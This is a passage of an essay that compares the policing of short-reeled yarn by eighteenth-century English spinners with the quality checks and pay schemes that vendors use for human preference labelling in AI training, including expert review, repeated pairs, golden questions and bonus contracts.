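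Developers also have to trust the vendor. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor, which recruits people to produce AI training data, lost Meta's business after a data breach. Within months it was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion. Losing a large customer is a serious penalty, but it evidently did not put off investors.

The founders of two of Mercor's rivals, Micro1 and Scale AI, have also criticised it for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Kulikova's Russian news report on the quarrel, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's head rejected accusations that the company was helping those clients copy models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The rivals' accusation is not evidence of a leak, but it points to a risk that the Norwich weavers did not face. Unlike a yarnmaker, who could sell a hank only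 once, a vendor could sell the same data to several customers, and the first would still have everything it had paid for.

### Keeping account of time

A vendor that pays by the hour also hands out paid time, and a labeller can keep some of it. Claiming an hour after working for forty minutes is similar to wetting the wool. Tracking programs time each task, and some also log mouse movements or take screenshots at intervals. A screenshot can show that a labeller had a film playing instead of the task, but it can also capture a private message or make another copy of a user's conversation.

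Records of people's work can leak. In April 2026 Meta began collecting detailed data on its employees' activity at work to improve its AI systems. By June it had paused the project because the data had become visible across the company, as TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* reports. A vendor that collects screenshots from labellers' homes would have similar data to protect.

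Labellers complain that the accounts leave out much of their time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States that the Communications Workers of America conducted with the campaign group TechEquity. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. A union survey may attract people with grievances, so these shares may not hold for all data workers.

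The respondents' median pay was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. A person at both medians earns $435 a week. If that person also spends eight hours waiting unpaid, the working week is 37 hours and the pay is about $11.76 an hour. This resembles the weavers' complaint about underweight bales, since the worker has supplied more than the employer's record shows.

Some vendors also assign each task an average estimated time. More than half of the workers with such estimates told the Communications Workers of America that the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and an unfamiliar task is likely to take longer.

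Time records are most useful when the time is implausibly short. The two answers about gold and silver necklaces in MultiPref totalled 409 words, which would take about a minute and forty seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. A labeller who chooses between them after fifteen seconds has almost certainly not read both in full, although one answer may have been so bad that a glance was enough to reject it.

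A long time is much weaker evidence of care. The labeller may have been thinking, or may have been away from the screen. Labellers who know that very quick answers attract attention can also choose at random and leave the page open for another two minutes. The vendor can set a minimum time, but this will mostly catch careless labellers who do not know about it.

A maximum time can do more harm. Suppose a vendor estimates three minutes for the question about how long cooked rice keeps. One labeller reads both answers, looks up official food-safety advice and finishes in five minutes. Another skims the answers for thirty seconds, picks the friendlier one and answers a text message before clicking. The second labeller's recorded time is two and a half minutes, which looks better than the first's. If the vendor gives more work to people who keep within the estimate, the first labeller has a good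 reason to stop looking things up.

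## Checking a sample of the work

Scales and clocks can show that wool or time is missing, but someone has to inspect the work to judge its quality. An employer with thousands of outworkers cannot inspect everything they send back, but can check a sample. The employer must then decide how large the sample should be and what a bad piece in it implies about the rest.

### Could anyone check all the yarn?

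In 1693 the master woolcombers and yarnmakers who supplied Norwich told Parliament that they employed too many spinners to physically check all their yarn before selling it. The Norwich weavers who bought the yarn replied that checking it was an easy way to prevent false and short reeling. Styles thinks the weavers may have been right about some of the yarn, but has little doubt that checking all of it would have been cumbersome.

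A rough calculation supports him. Rewinding a Yorkshire hank to measure it took 560 turns of the reel. At one turn a second, which is a guess at a comfortable speed, each hank would take more than nine minutes, and the twenty-four hanks from a pound of wool would take about three and three-quarter hours.

Sampling was much quicker. If a spinner always used the same undersized reel, every hank was short, and the employer only had to measure one. Other spinners may have miscounted only now and then. If six of the twenty-four hanks were short, an employer who measured three at random had a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one, and measuring eight raised the chance to 94 per cent. A single short hank was also enough to convict a spinner, as it was for Betty Dagnell in 1785.

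The Norwich weavers' company had its own powers to search for bad yarn. In the seventeenth century it mostly used them when yarn entered the city or went on public sale there, so the searchers did not have to travel round the villages. But a yarnmaker's stock came from many spinners, so a searcher who found a short hank in Norwich probably could not tell who had reeled it.

### The inspector's round

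In the later eighteenth century, worsted manufacturers sent inspectors to the villages where the spinners lived, at first through private associations and from 1777 under the Worsted Acts. Guilds had often relied on their own members or part-time officials to search for bad work, but the inspectors under the Acts were full-time and well paid. They followed regular circuits, kept exhaustive paper records, and worked under systematic supervision. Styles traces these methods to the excise service, which collected taxes on goods such as soap.

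A fixed circuit made it harder for an inspector to keep returning to a few convenient villages. His records would have helped his employers check whether he had made his rounds and whether a spinner had returned short hanks before. But spinners who knew when to expect him could presumably take more care that week and less the next.

The inspectors caught more people. Cheshire's records show eight convictions for false and short reeling of worsted in the five years from 1770 to 1774, and an average of fifty-six a year from 1778 to 1782. Convictions rose because inspectors went looking for short hanks; dishonesty among spinners is unlikely to have increased thirty-five-fold, as the yearly conviction rate did. The figures therefore reflect the inspectors' activity more than the quality of the yarn. To estimate what share of hanks were short, the inspectors would have had to measure hanks at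 random and count the good ones as well.

The system long outlasted hand spinning. According to *Policing the Factory*, the Worsted Committee's inspectors prosecuted thousands of workers in the north of England between 1777 and 1968, for offences that included taking home scraps and wasting the employer's time.

### Asking an expert

A vendor can ask an expert, perhaps a manager or a senior labeller, to check part of a labeller's work. Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, describe this as the industry's usual method of quality control. However, the expert can offer only another opinion, whereas a reel measured the length of a spinner's yarn.

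The vendor picks some of the labeller's pairs at random, the expert chooses the better answer in each, and the vendor counts how often the two people agree. For one pair, let p be the share of careful people who would choose answer A, and q the chance that the expert chooses it. A labeller with commitment level η, who judges that share of the items with care and guesses on the rest, will agree with the expert with probability

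1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

Over many pairs, the expected rate of agreement is

(1 + c̄η)/2,

where c̄ is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2). It measures how strongly the expert and careful labellers lean the same way. If they all always prefer the same answer, c̄ is 1, and a fully committed labeller agrees with the expert every time. If careful people are evenly divided about every pair, c̄ is 0. Every labeller then agrees with the expert half the time, including those who read nothing.

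Suppose, for illustration, that c̄ is 0.3, as it would be if careful labellers and the expert each had about a 77 per cent chance of choosing the more popular answer in every pair. A labeller with an η of 1 would then agree with the expert 65 per cent of the time, and one with an η of 0.8 would agree 62 per cent.

The vendor wants to tell these two labellers apart, with a 5 per cent risk of failing the first and a 5 per cent risk of passing the second. By the normal approximation, the number of checks it needs is

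[1.645 × (s₁ + s₀) / (a₁ − a₀)]²,

where a₁ and a₀ are the two rates of agreement and each s is the square root of a(1 − a), which measures how much the result of a single check varies. The answer is about 2,800. If the expert spends three minutes on each pair, it takes about 139 hours to assess one labeller.

Liu and colleagues prove that counting agreements is the best use a vendor can make of these results, so cleverer statistics will not help. They also calculate a limit for any method at all, even one in which the tester somehow knows p for every pair. The risks of the two mistakes, added together, are always at least

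½ × e^(−nD),

where n is the number of checks and D measures how different the two labellers' choices look on a typical pair. D is small when careful people often disagree, because honest minority choices then look much like guesses. If opinion is divided in the same way on every pair, and the vendor accepts a combined risk of 10 per cent, the formula gives these minimum numbers of checks for telling an η of 1 from an η of 0.8:

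| Careful people who prefer the more popular answer | Fewest possible checks |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 1,942 |
| 80 per cent | 153 |
| 95 per cent | 28 |

Liu and colleagues find that even the best possible method would need roughly 100 to 500 checks for three real datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. A fourth, Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These results depend on estimates of p, which came from human ratings for HelpSteer but from AI models for the other three, so they may not reflect how divided people are.

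The vendor in the illustration needs about 2,800 checks, many more than 500, because it does not know p. It has only the choice of an expert, who is also inconsistent. If the expert always picked the more popular answer, the vendor would need about 680 checks.

Even a few hundred checks are expensive. If a labeller judges 1,000 pairs a week and the vendor assesses every labeller weekly, an expert has to redo a large part of the work. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could hire the experts as labellers.

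### Asking the same question twice

A cheaper check is to show labellers some of their own pairs again and see whether they make the same choices. This self-consistency check needs neither an expert nor a right answer, and it does not penalise labellers for unusual tastes as long as those tastes stay the same.

Someone who guesses will match their earlier choice half the time. Someone who judges with care will usually repeat it, but may honestly waver between two good answers. Liu and colleagues write the chance of a match for a careful labeller as 1 − δ/2. If δ is 0, careful labellers never change their minds, and if it is 1, their second choice is no better than a guess. For a labeller with commitment level η, the chance of a match is

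η(1 − δ)/2 + 1/2.

Suppose δ is 0.1. The fully committed labeller in the illustration now has a 95 per cent chance of a match on each pair, and the one with an η of 0.8 has an 86 per cent chance. The gap is nine points instead of three, and the results vary less from one pair to the next, so the vendor needs only about 107 repeats. The first labeller should match on about 102 and the second on about 92, so 98 would be a reasonable pass mark. At three minutes a pair, the repeats take a little over five hours of the labeller's time.

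The formula assumes that a labeller is careful both times or neither time. If lapses in attention were independent, the second labeller would match only about 79 per cent of the time, and about 40 repeats would be enough.

The value of δ is a bigger uncertainty. Liu and colleagues assumed several values and simulated the matches from their formula, with 10,000 trials at each setting. In these simulations, repeats outperformed even the theoretical limit for expert review over a wide range of sample sizes. The simulations confirm the arithmetic but don't measure how often careful people change their minds.

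People presumably waver most on close pairs, where expert review also works worst. Suppose every careful person in the illustration is torn and would choose the more popular answer 77 per cent of the time. A careful labeller would then repeat their own choice only 65 per cent of the time, no more often than they would agree with the expert. Repeats work much better than expert review only if people's tastes differ but are fairly stable.

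A worker can also be consistent without being careful. If Ellen Atherton always used the same undersized reel, her hanks would have matched each other. A labeller will match their earlier choices if they always click on the longer answer, remember the pair and copy what they chose before, or use an AI tool that answers consistently. The vendor can at least catch people who always click on the left by swapping the two answers the second time.

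### Questions with known answers

Golden questions, for which the vendor has settled the right answers in advance, can catch some of these habits. The vendor hides them among the ordinary pairs and counts the labeller's mistakes. Liu and colleagues give two criteria for choosing them. The answer should be certain, since a labeller who gets a doubtful question "wrong" may only hold a minority view. The questions should also look like ordinary work, or labellers will take care only over them. A labeller who cannot recognise a golden question has to treat any pair as a possible test, whereas a spinner might know when the inspector was due.

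A vendor needs fewer golden questions if careful labellers never miss one, because any mistake then shows that a labeller was not careful. Someone with an η of 0.8 gets each question right 90 per cent of the time, and has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting 29 right in a row. But careful labellers do make mistakes. If they miss one question in a hundred, about a quarter of them will get at least one of the 29 wrong, so the vendor should allow a mistake or two and ask more questions.

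Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. A small set is easier to cheat, and they cite 2018 work by Checco and colleagues on how labellers can defeat these questions by working together.

To find suitable pairs in a large dataset, Liu and colleagues suggest taking those for which an existing reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50 per cent. Human experts can then remove any that seem doubtful. The researchers tried one reward model on six datasets. In most, its predictions for the tenth of pairs it was most certain about matched the recorded preferences more than 90 per cent of the time.

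Choosing golden questions from the pairs a reward model is most certain about saves much work. But if the labellers whose choices trained the model favoured long answers, it may be most certain about pairs in which one answer is much longer, and a labeller who always clicks on the longer one would then pass. Because tired labellers can still spot large differences, golden questions are probably better at finding people who click at random than people who skim.

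Liu and colleagues tested how much it matters whether golden questions look like ordinary ones. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked each person to choose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, which looked like the rest for 45 people. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. In the task description, the researchers promised everyone a bonus worth half the basic payment for passing the attention check.

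People who got both ordinary-looking questions right chose the expected answer on 92.2 per cent of the seven remaining pairs, compared with 81.1 per cent for people who missed at least one. For the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 per cent. The ordinary-looking questions therefore distinguished better labellers from worse ones more sharply, with a gap of about 11 points rather than 7.

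The result is plausible, but the experiment was small. On seven pairs, a gap of 11 points is about four-fifths of one answer, and a gap of 7 points is half of one. With only 45 people in each group, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. The seven ordinary pairs had fairly clear answers, so the experiment cannot show whether people who pass golden questions are also careful with close pairs. Two golden questions are a weak test of any one person, since someone who guesses has a one in four chance of passing both.

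### When a careful labeller fails

The vendor in the illustration accepted a 5 per cent risk of failing a careful labeller on each test. A careful labeller tested weekly for a year therefore has about a 93 per cent chance of failing at least once. If one failure meant dismissal, few careful labellers would still have their jobs at the end of the year.

A failed test is also weaker evidence when most labellers are careful. Suppose that 90 labellers out of 100 have an η of 1 and the other ten have an η of 0.8. In one round of tests, four or five of the careful labellers and nine or ten of the others will fail, so about a third of those who fail will have done nothing wrong. The vendor could reasonably retest everyone who fails before cutting their pay.

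A magistrate could settle a dispute over a short hank by having it measured again. Labellers have no similar way to show that they were careful. The vendor may not want to tell them which golden question they missed, because they could warn others about it, and it is hard for them to dispute a question they haven't seen. A labeller who fails a self-consistency check can only say they changed their mind, which a careless labeller could also claim.

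Not every labeller sees checks as a threat. Liu and colleagues quote someone who said they had earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and complained about people who tried to cheat the system and then protested when they lost their access and pay. Careful labellers may well want the vendor to find cheats, as long as it doesn't mistake careful work for cheating.

### Who checks the reviewer?

Experts can be careless too. If an expert judges a share r of the pairs with care and guesses on the rest, the expected agreement with a labeller becomes

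(1 + c̄ηr)/2.

When c̄ is 0.3, a fully committed labeller and an expert with an r of 0.8 agree 62 per cent of the time. A fully committed expert and a labeller with an η of 0.8 agree at the same rate. The vendor cannot tell from this rate which of the two was guessing, and may blame the labeller because the other person is called an expert.

The vendor can learn more about its experts by giving each one a random selection of work from many labellers. An expert who agrees with all of them less often than other experts do is probably careless, or at least has unusual tastes. The vendor can also give its experts repeated pairs and golden questions. Somebody still has to decide the golden answers, but a few people can discuss a hundred questions at length, while they couldn't do that for every label.

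These calculations apply only if the expert chooses without seeing the labeller's choice. A busy expert who sees it first can approve it without judging the pair, and will then report almost perfect agreement. Similarly, an inspector who never found a short hank might have had an honest district, or might not have inspected the yarn. His employers could have found out by measuring some of the yarn he had passed. A vendor can ask a second expert to judge the same pairs, but in the illustration two careful experts would agree only 65 per cent of the time.

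Error rates for whole datasets are just as hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues state that noise exceeds 20 per cent in many preference datasets, citing several papers, including the 2023 report on Meta's Llama 2 model. Suppose that 20 per cent of the labels in a dataset differ from the choice most careful people would make. If careful people never disagreed, the labellers must have guessed on 40 per cent of the pairs, since half of their guesses would be right by chance. If careful people split 80 to 20 on every pair, the labellers may not have guessed at all.

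## Paying by the piece, by the hour and by result

An employer who can measure part of a job can pay for that part and hope the rest gets done too. Worsted manufacturers paid for yarn of a stated fineness, and many woollen clothiers paid by weight. Labelling vendors usually pay by the task or by the hour. Each method gives workers a reason to increase, or appear to increase, whatever they are paid for.

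### By the hank or by the pound

In the early 1770s, according to Styles, Yorkshire manufacturers paid about 25 per cent more for spinning yarn at twenty-four hanks to the pound than at eighteen. If these were prices for a pound of wool, as seems likely, the spinner made a third more yarn for a quarter more money, so she earned about 6 per cent less per hank for yarn that was harder to spin. She therefore had good reason to accept the higher rate but return short hanks of coarser yarn.

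A woollen spinner paid by weight could earn more by spinning a thicker thread. If she drew a tenth fewer yards from each pound, she could spin, and be paid for, about 11 per cent more pounds in the same time. The usual extra pay for finer thread would have reduced the gain. The water and oil that hid missing wool also raised her pay, because she was paid for ounces she had not spun.

Employers had their own ways of paying less than the stated price. The economic historians Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, describe the accounts of Thomas Griggs, who made worsted cloth at Ballingdon in Essex in the 1740s and 1750s. Griggs quoted a rate for each kind of yarn, then deducted an amount that depended on the state of trade, usually one or two pence a pound. Between 1747 and 1759 he paid the full rate only a couple of times. One of his books lists quoted rates of around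 10 pence a pound and payments of just over 7, so a spinner who returned perfect yarn could still lose more than a quarter of the price.

### When the yarn came back

In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider argue that a manufacturer who paid by the piece had little reason to care how long a spinner worked. He did care how soon the yarn arrived, because he had weavers to supply and orders to fill. A spinner could earn extra for quick delivery, but an ordinary piece rate did not reward it.

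Griggs's cashbook shows how much the pace varied. It covers 32 weeks in 1758 and 1759 and records payments to 69 spinners. Widow Watson brought in 63 pounds of yarn, mostly one pound at a time and often more than once a week, while a spinner called Clarke usually came once a fortnight. Spinners averaged 3.36 pounds a week, with a top quartile of 4.13 and a bottom quartile of 2. A manufacturer who needed 300 pounds in a week would want about 90 spinners at the average pace, but 150 at the bottom-quartile pace. He could allow for slow spinners by putting out more wool than he needed, but that would leave more of it in other people's houses.

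The farming year also affected delivery. According to *A History of Western Society*, thread ran short in spring and late summer, when whole villages were busy planting and haymaking. Merchants blamed the spinners' laziness and concluded that high wages gave them too little reason to work. Suppose a spinner wants 10 pence a week and no more. At 4 pence a pound she has to spin two and a half pounds, but at 5 pence she can stop after two. If most spinners did this, a merchant who raised his rates to get more yarn would get less.

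The economic historian Robert Allen has also argued that spinners aimed at a fixed income, and has assumed that they typically worked 100 of a possible 250 days. Humphries and Schneider disagree, finding that spinners were generally poor and valued the money, and that many worked full time whenever they had wool and could find little else to do. When they stopped, it was often because the merchant had no wool for them. The eighteenth-century writer Frederick Eden thought that a single woman could spin six pounds a week and a married woman only two and a half, but in surviving accounts the difference is 25 per cent at most. This suggests that many married women worked nearly full time, although the accounts generally record yarn and payments rather than hours. Clarke may have spun steadily for a fortnight before each visit, or spun for one week and done something else in the other. Humphries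 and Schneider think steady spinning more likely.

*Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism*, an essay by E. P. Thompson, gives a more general account of such habits. Thompson describes people whose working day grew or shrank to fit the task, and who did not sharply separate work from the rest of life. He thought this way of working remained important in village and domestic industries. He also describes weeks that began idly and ended in a rush, with Monday an unofficial holiday known as Saint Monday.

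Later historians disagree about how common this was. *The Working Week in the Long Nineteenth Century* (Tiratelli, 2022) reviews their findings. Court records from the rural south-west between 1500 and 1700 suggest long, regular hours, while the accounts of a London masonry firm show irregular work that depended mainly on demand. Tiratelli's own evidence, from the dates of political meetings and riots, suggests that Saint Monday was widespread in the early nineteenth century. But wedding dates show much less sign of it in the countryside, so it may have had little effect on a woman spinning in Swaledale, whose work probably depended more on the harvest and on whether the shopkeeper had any wool.

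### Effort that earns nothing

Piece rates also affect how people divide their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a job with several parts, such as making many pieces and making them well. The worker responds to pay and has limited attention. In the version relevant here, the worker minds only how much total effort the job takes, not how it is divided. The employer can measure the number of pieces but not their quality.

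Let t₁ be the worker's effort on speed and t₂ the effort on care. The employer pays a₁ for each unit of the first, a₂ for each unit of the second, and a fixed sum b. If C is the cost of the effort to the worker, a worker who thinks only of pay tries to make this as large as possible:

b + a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

An extra unit of effort is equally tiring whether it goes into speed or care, so the worker gains by moving effort from care to speed if a₁ is larger than a₂. An employer who cannot measure care has to set a₂ at zero, and any reward for speed then draws effort away from care. Raising b makes the worker better off but does not change this choice.

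Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract in such cases, even when the employer can measure output accurately and workers respond strongly to incentives. This holds only if people will do some careful work without extra pay. If the employer measures care poorly, paying for care makes the worker's income depend partly on luck. The reward for care then has to be small, and so does the reward for speed, or workers will neglect care.

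Suppose a vendor pays 75 cents for each pair of answers. A labeller who spends three minutes on each pair earns $15 an hour, and one who skims each pair in a minute earns $45. If the vendor doubles the rate to encourage better work, the careful labeller earns $30 and the skimmer $90, so working carefully now costs a labeller $60 an hour in lost earnings, up from $30. If the vendor instead pays $15 an hour, both earn the same.

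Hourly pay removes the reason to rush but may leave little reason to work. Thompson quotes a story from Daniel Defoe about an old wheelwright, paid by the week, who was mending a cart. When a passer-by wished God's speed to his labour, he replied, "I don't care whether he does or no, 'tis Day-Work."

Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that employers will rely more on performance pay when people work at home, because employers cannot easily stop them doing other things. This fits the hand spinner, who might have had a meal to cook and whose yarn the manufacturer could measure. For labelling, working at home makes the choice harder. A labeller may have as many distractions, which favours paying by the task, but the vendor cannot easily measure care, which favours paying by the hour.

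Dividing the work differently might help. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. A vendor could pay one group by result for checking sums and computer programs, and another by the hour for comparing essays. The theory does not predict how much quality would improve, which depends on how far labellers trade care for speed and how many would read carefully anyway.

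### Paid tasks and unpaid time

Many labellers are now paid an hourly rate that works partly like a piece rate. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than fifty contractors for its 2025 investigation of Outlier and its competitors. Workers described an on-screen timer that allotted a fixed time to each task. Those who needed longer could give up and lose the pay for that task, or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, workers who didn't finish within the extra time got nothing.

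Suppose a task pays $15 for the first hour and half that rate for up to thirty minutes more. A labeller who finishes after an hour and a half earns $18.75, or $12.50 an hour. One still checking a source when time runs out earns nothing. In the last few minutes, almost any answer the system will accept is worth more to the labeller than a better one that arrives late. An American teacher told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document. The system had flagged two problems, but the teacher could find only one of them and so risked not being paid for the task.

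Training is often unpaid as well. A man in Brighton whom AlgorithmWatch calls John began working for Outlier at $15 an hour. After three months he had done about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he had earned an average of $11.25 an hour. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. A worker in Portugal estimated the rate at about $4 an hour with all unpaid work included, and one in Germany estimated $7. These are individual estimates, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

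AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the global South, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. Unpaid training could affect the labels as well as the labeller's income, because workers have a reason to hurry through the instructions that explain what the developer wants.

In the 2025 survey by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, 86 per cent of the American data workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food and medical care, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer. For people in this position, losing a payment of $15 or $20 can matter a lot.

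### Aiming just above the pass mark

A vendor that checks some of the labels can also pay according to the results. Liu and colleagues compare two such contracts. Under a bonus contract, the labeller gets a basic payment, plus a fixed bonus if enough of the n checked items pass. Under a proportional contract, each checked item that passes adds to the pay. Companies often choose bonuses because they are simple.

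Liu and colleagues measure both contracts against an ideal in which the company can see the commitment level η, the share of items the labeller judges with care, and pay for it directly. With real checks, the company also has to compensate the labeller for the risk of bad luck, so it does worse than in the ideal case. Its loss shrinks as the number of checks grows, in proportion to

- 1/√(n log n) under the bonus contract
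- 1/n under the proportional contract.

Raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the loss to about 44 per cent of its former size under the bonus and to 25 per cent under proportional pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

The bonus result may arise because labellers can work out that a careful worker should hardly ever fail a long test by bad luck, and so take a little less care.

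Suppose the vendor shows labellers some pairs twice, and a fully committed labeller makes the same choice 95 per cent of the time. The bonus is $20. Raising η by 0.01 from about 0.9 takes effort that the labeller values at 30 cents. The labeller adds care until a further 0.01 would raise the expected bonus by less than 30 cents. The rough results below use the normal approximation. The last two rows give the standard deviation of pay, which measures how much pay varies through luck.

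| | 100 checks | 400 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected match rate above the pass mark | 4.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Chance of missing the bonus | 4.7 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| Variation in pay, bonus contract | $4.22 | $2.81 |
| Variation in pay, proportional contract | $1.95 | $0.98 |

With 400 checks, the labeller takes less care and moves closer to the pass mark, because extra care far above it earns almost nothing. If the labeller had stayed 4.9 points above the mark, the 400 checks would have cut the chance of missing the bonus to about one in 2,500.

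The formula comes from the same reasoning. Let z be the labeller's margin above the pass mark, in standard deviations of the match rate. A little more care raises the chance of passing by an amount proportional to √n × e^(−z²/2). The labeller stops adding care when this gain only just makes up for the extra effort, which does not depend on n. So e^(−z²/2) shrinks as 1/√n, and z grows only about as fast as √(log n). The chance of failing is roughly proportional to e^(−z²/2)/z, so it shrinks as 1/√(n log n). The variance of pay, and with it the company's loss, shrinks at the same rate.

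Proportional pay has no threshold to reach. In the example, the vendor could pay about 67 cents for each percentage point of matches. Raising η by 0.01 would then earn the labeller another 30 cents on average, whatever the starting level, and luck would matter less as the number of checks grew.

Better checks reduce the loss too. If a labeller passes each check with probability (1 + cη)/2, the loss under proportional pay is proportional to 1/(In), where

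I = c² / (1 − c²η²).

Here c measures how strongly the result responds to care. When η is 0.9, a vendor using expert review (c = 0.3) needs about 24 times as many checks as one using repeated pairs (c = 0.9).

These results depend on the labeller disliking risk. Someone who cares only about average pay is not bothered by luck, and the company can reach the ideal with proportional pay and a single check. Risk aversion seems a fair assumption for people who worry about their bills. The labeller must also be able to choose any level of care. Frick and colleagues showed in earlier work that if only a few levels were possible, the loss under a bonus would shrink exponentially. Continuous effort seems more realistic, since a person can always read slightly less closely. However, the model also assumes that the labeller knows the rules and calculates well, and that the company knows how the labeller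 values money and effort, while few real labellers or vendors could do these calculations.

The model's most important simplification for a vendor that pays by the task is that it fixes the number of items, so it leaves out the labeller's choice between judging twenty pairs carefully and skimming sixty. If the labeller in the earlier example can gain $30 an hour by skimming, a $20 bonus for a week's work will do little to prevent it. Proportional pay also rewards whatever the check measures, so a vendor that pays for matches on repeated pairs gives labellers a reason to remember their earlier answers.

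### Would higher pay mean better work?

According to Humphries and Schneider, the historians Alice Clark and Deborah Valenze argued that merchants squeezed spinners' wages and that women responded by embezzling wool and yarn. Humphries and Schneider find that most spinners earned only 3 or 4 pence a day, so the penny an illegal buyer might pay for an ounce of good wool would have mattered more to them than to someone better paid.

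The timing of employers' complaints suggests that poverty was not the only cause of fraud. Styles finds that complaints began in Norwich and Essex when the industries there were growing quickly and needed more spinners, and in Yorkshire in 1764 after a similar boom. If low pay were the only cause, one might expect more complaints when work was scarce and spinners were most desperate. But complaints are a poor measure of fraud, because an employer short of yarn has more reason to notice a bad hank.

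A shortage of spinners did not necessarily make them well paid either. Humphries and Schneider find that piece rates fell slightly relative to the cost of living between the late sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Suffolk yarn masters met every year to fix the rates together. Without breaking such an agreement, a master could still attract spinners by overlooking short hanks. If he accepted 525 yards as a full hank of 560, he was paying almost 7 per cent more a yard. Some short reeling may therefore have been an unofficial pay rise.

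Employers' statements about wages need similar caution. In 1760 George Wansey, a clothier in Wiltshire, complained that spinners' wages had risen strangely and that his workers had become "scarce, saucy and bad". He expected his profits to be £100 lower than the year before. His accounts show a profit of £630, up from £521 in 1759.

In data labelling, the Communications Workers of America argue that workers' lack of control over their jobs lowers output and makes AI systems riskier. Their survey supports the first step of this argument, since many workers reported tight time limits and poor training. The union asked workers about their conditions but did not grade their labels, so the survey can't show how much quality suffers or whether higher pay alone would improve it.

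A higher hourly wage could help by making the job more worth keeping. A labeller has more to lose from dismissal if the next job pays less, and good labellers may stay longer. John had stopped working for Outlier by the time AlgorithmWatch published his story. But a higher rate can discourage care if some of the time that careful work takes is unpaid. A labeller who spends two unpaid minutes looking up how long cooked rice keeps gives up 50 cents in pay from other tasks at $15 an hour, and a dollar at $30 an hour.

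## Who has a reason to enforce the standard

A manufacturer who found a short hank could dock the spinner's pay, stop giving her wool or take her before a magistrate. Each of these took effort, and when spinners were scarce he could lose more by punishing her than by accepting the yarn. In some places the man who suffered from the bad yarn did not employ the spinner. Labelling often has the same problem, because careless labels harm the developer but the vendor decides which labellers keep working.

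### Essex and Norwich

The worsted manufacturers of Essex employed both spinners and weavers, so they had to sell the cloth that short yarn spoiled. The guilds in Colchester, the main centre, could search for faulty work only in the town and the land it controlled, but the spinners lived all over the Essex countryside.

The manufacturers turned to Parliament instead. In 1609, Styles reports, they had a clause added to an Act against embezzlement. It set reeling dimensions, but only for yarn supplied to worsted makers in six named Essex towns. A magistrate could make a spinner who returned short yarn compensate her employer, and could order corporal punishment if she could not pay. The Act described offenders as "poor and altogether unable to make recompence", so its promoters presumably expected most of them to be physically punished. Styles found no evidence that anybody used the clause,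 but the records that might show its use have not survived.

The Norwich weavers, who did not employ the spinners, acted against the yarnmakers they bought from. A city rule let the weavers' company police the sale of defective yarn. The Privy Council confirmed this power in 1617, and Acts of 1650 and 1662 renewed it. The company's searchers could seize bad yarn and fine the seller. The weavers left the yarnmakers to deal with the spinners.

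The yarnmakers resisted for much of the century, challenging the weavers in the higher courts, petitioning the Privy Council and opposing both Acts. In 1693 they asked Parliament for a company of their own. They argued that they had too many spinners to check all the yarn, and that dismissing a dishonest spinner did no good because she could always find work with another master. The weavers answered that the yarnmakers knowingly allowed the fraud, and told them to get a law like the one in Essex against dishonest spinners.

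Each side seems to have been right about the other. A yarnmaker who dismissed a spinner lost her yarn to a competitor. But he also had little reason to mind if her hanks were short. If he put out a pound of wool to be spun at twenty-four hanks to the pound, he got twenty-four hanks back whether or not they were full. As long as he could sell them by the hank at the usual price, the fraud cost him nothing and the weaver bore the whole loss, even if the spinner had kept an ounce of the yarnmaker's wool.

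Short reeling was so common that Styles concludes yarnmakers often tolerated it. The weavers' searches gave yarnmakers some reason to enforce the standard, but only for yarn that the searchers happened to measure.

### The Yorkshire inspectors

Manufacturers around Bradford and Halifax, like those in Essex, employed their own spinners and bore the cost of short yarn directly, but few had much reason to go to court over it. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, observes that it was rarely worth a clothier's while to prosecute a poor man, even one badly at fault. Magistrates could also be hard to find. According to *An eighteenth-century magistrate as detective*, none lived in the parish of Halifax in 1751, although a 1764 estimate put its population at over 40,000.

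In June 1764 a group of well-connected Yorkshire manufacturers and merchants announced a private association to share the burden of enforcement. Members' subscriptions paid for prosecutions and for the salaries of at least two inspectors, who looked for offenders. Styles thinks the promoters probably took the idea from Scotland, where a public board already employed inspectors to find badly reeled linen yarn. The *York Courant* reported eighteen convictions in 1764 and 1765, but the total was almost certainly higher.

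The association was weak because membership was voluntary. A manufacturer who left saved his subscription and could attract spinners by accepting short hanks, which amounted to an unadvertised pay rise. During a boom he might think accepting short hanks worthwhile if it got him enough yarn to keep his weavers busy.

Economists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. With invented figures, a manufacturer's monthly profit might depend on his own conduct and a rival's as follows:

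| | His rival prosecutes | His rival overlooks short hanks |
|---|---|---|
| He prosecutes | £10 | £5 |
| He overlooks short hanks | £12 | £7 |

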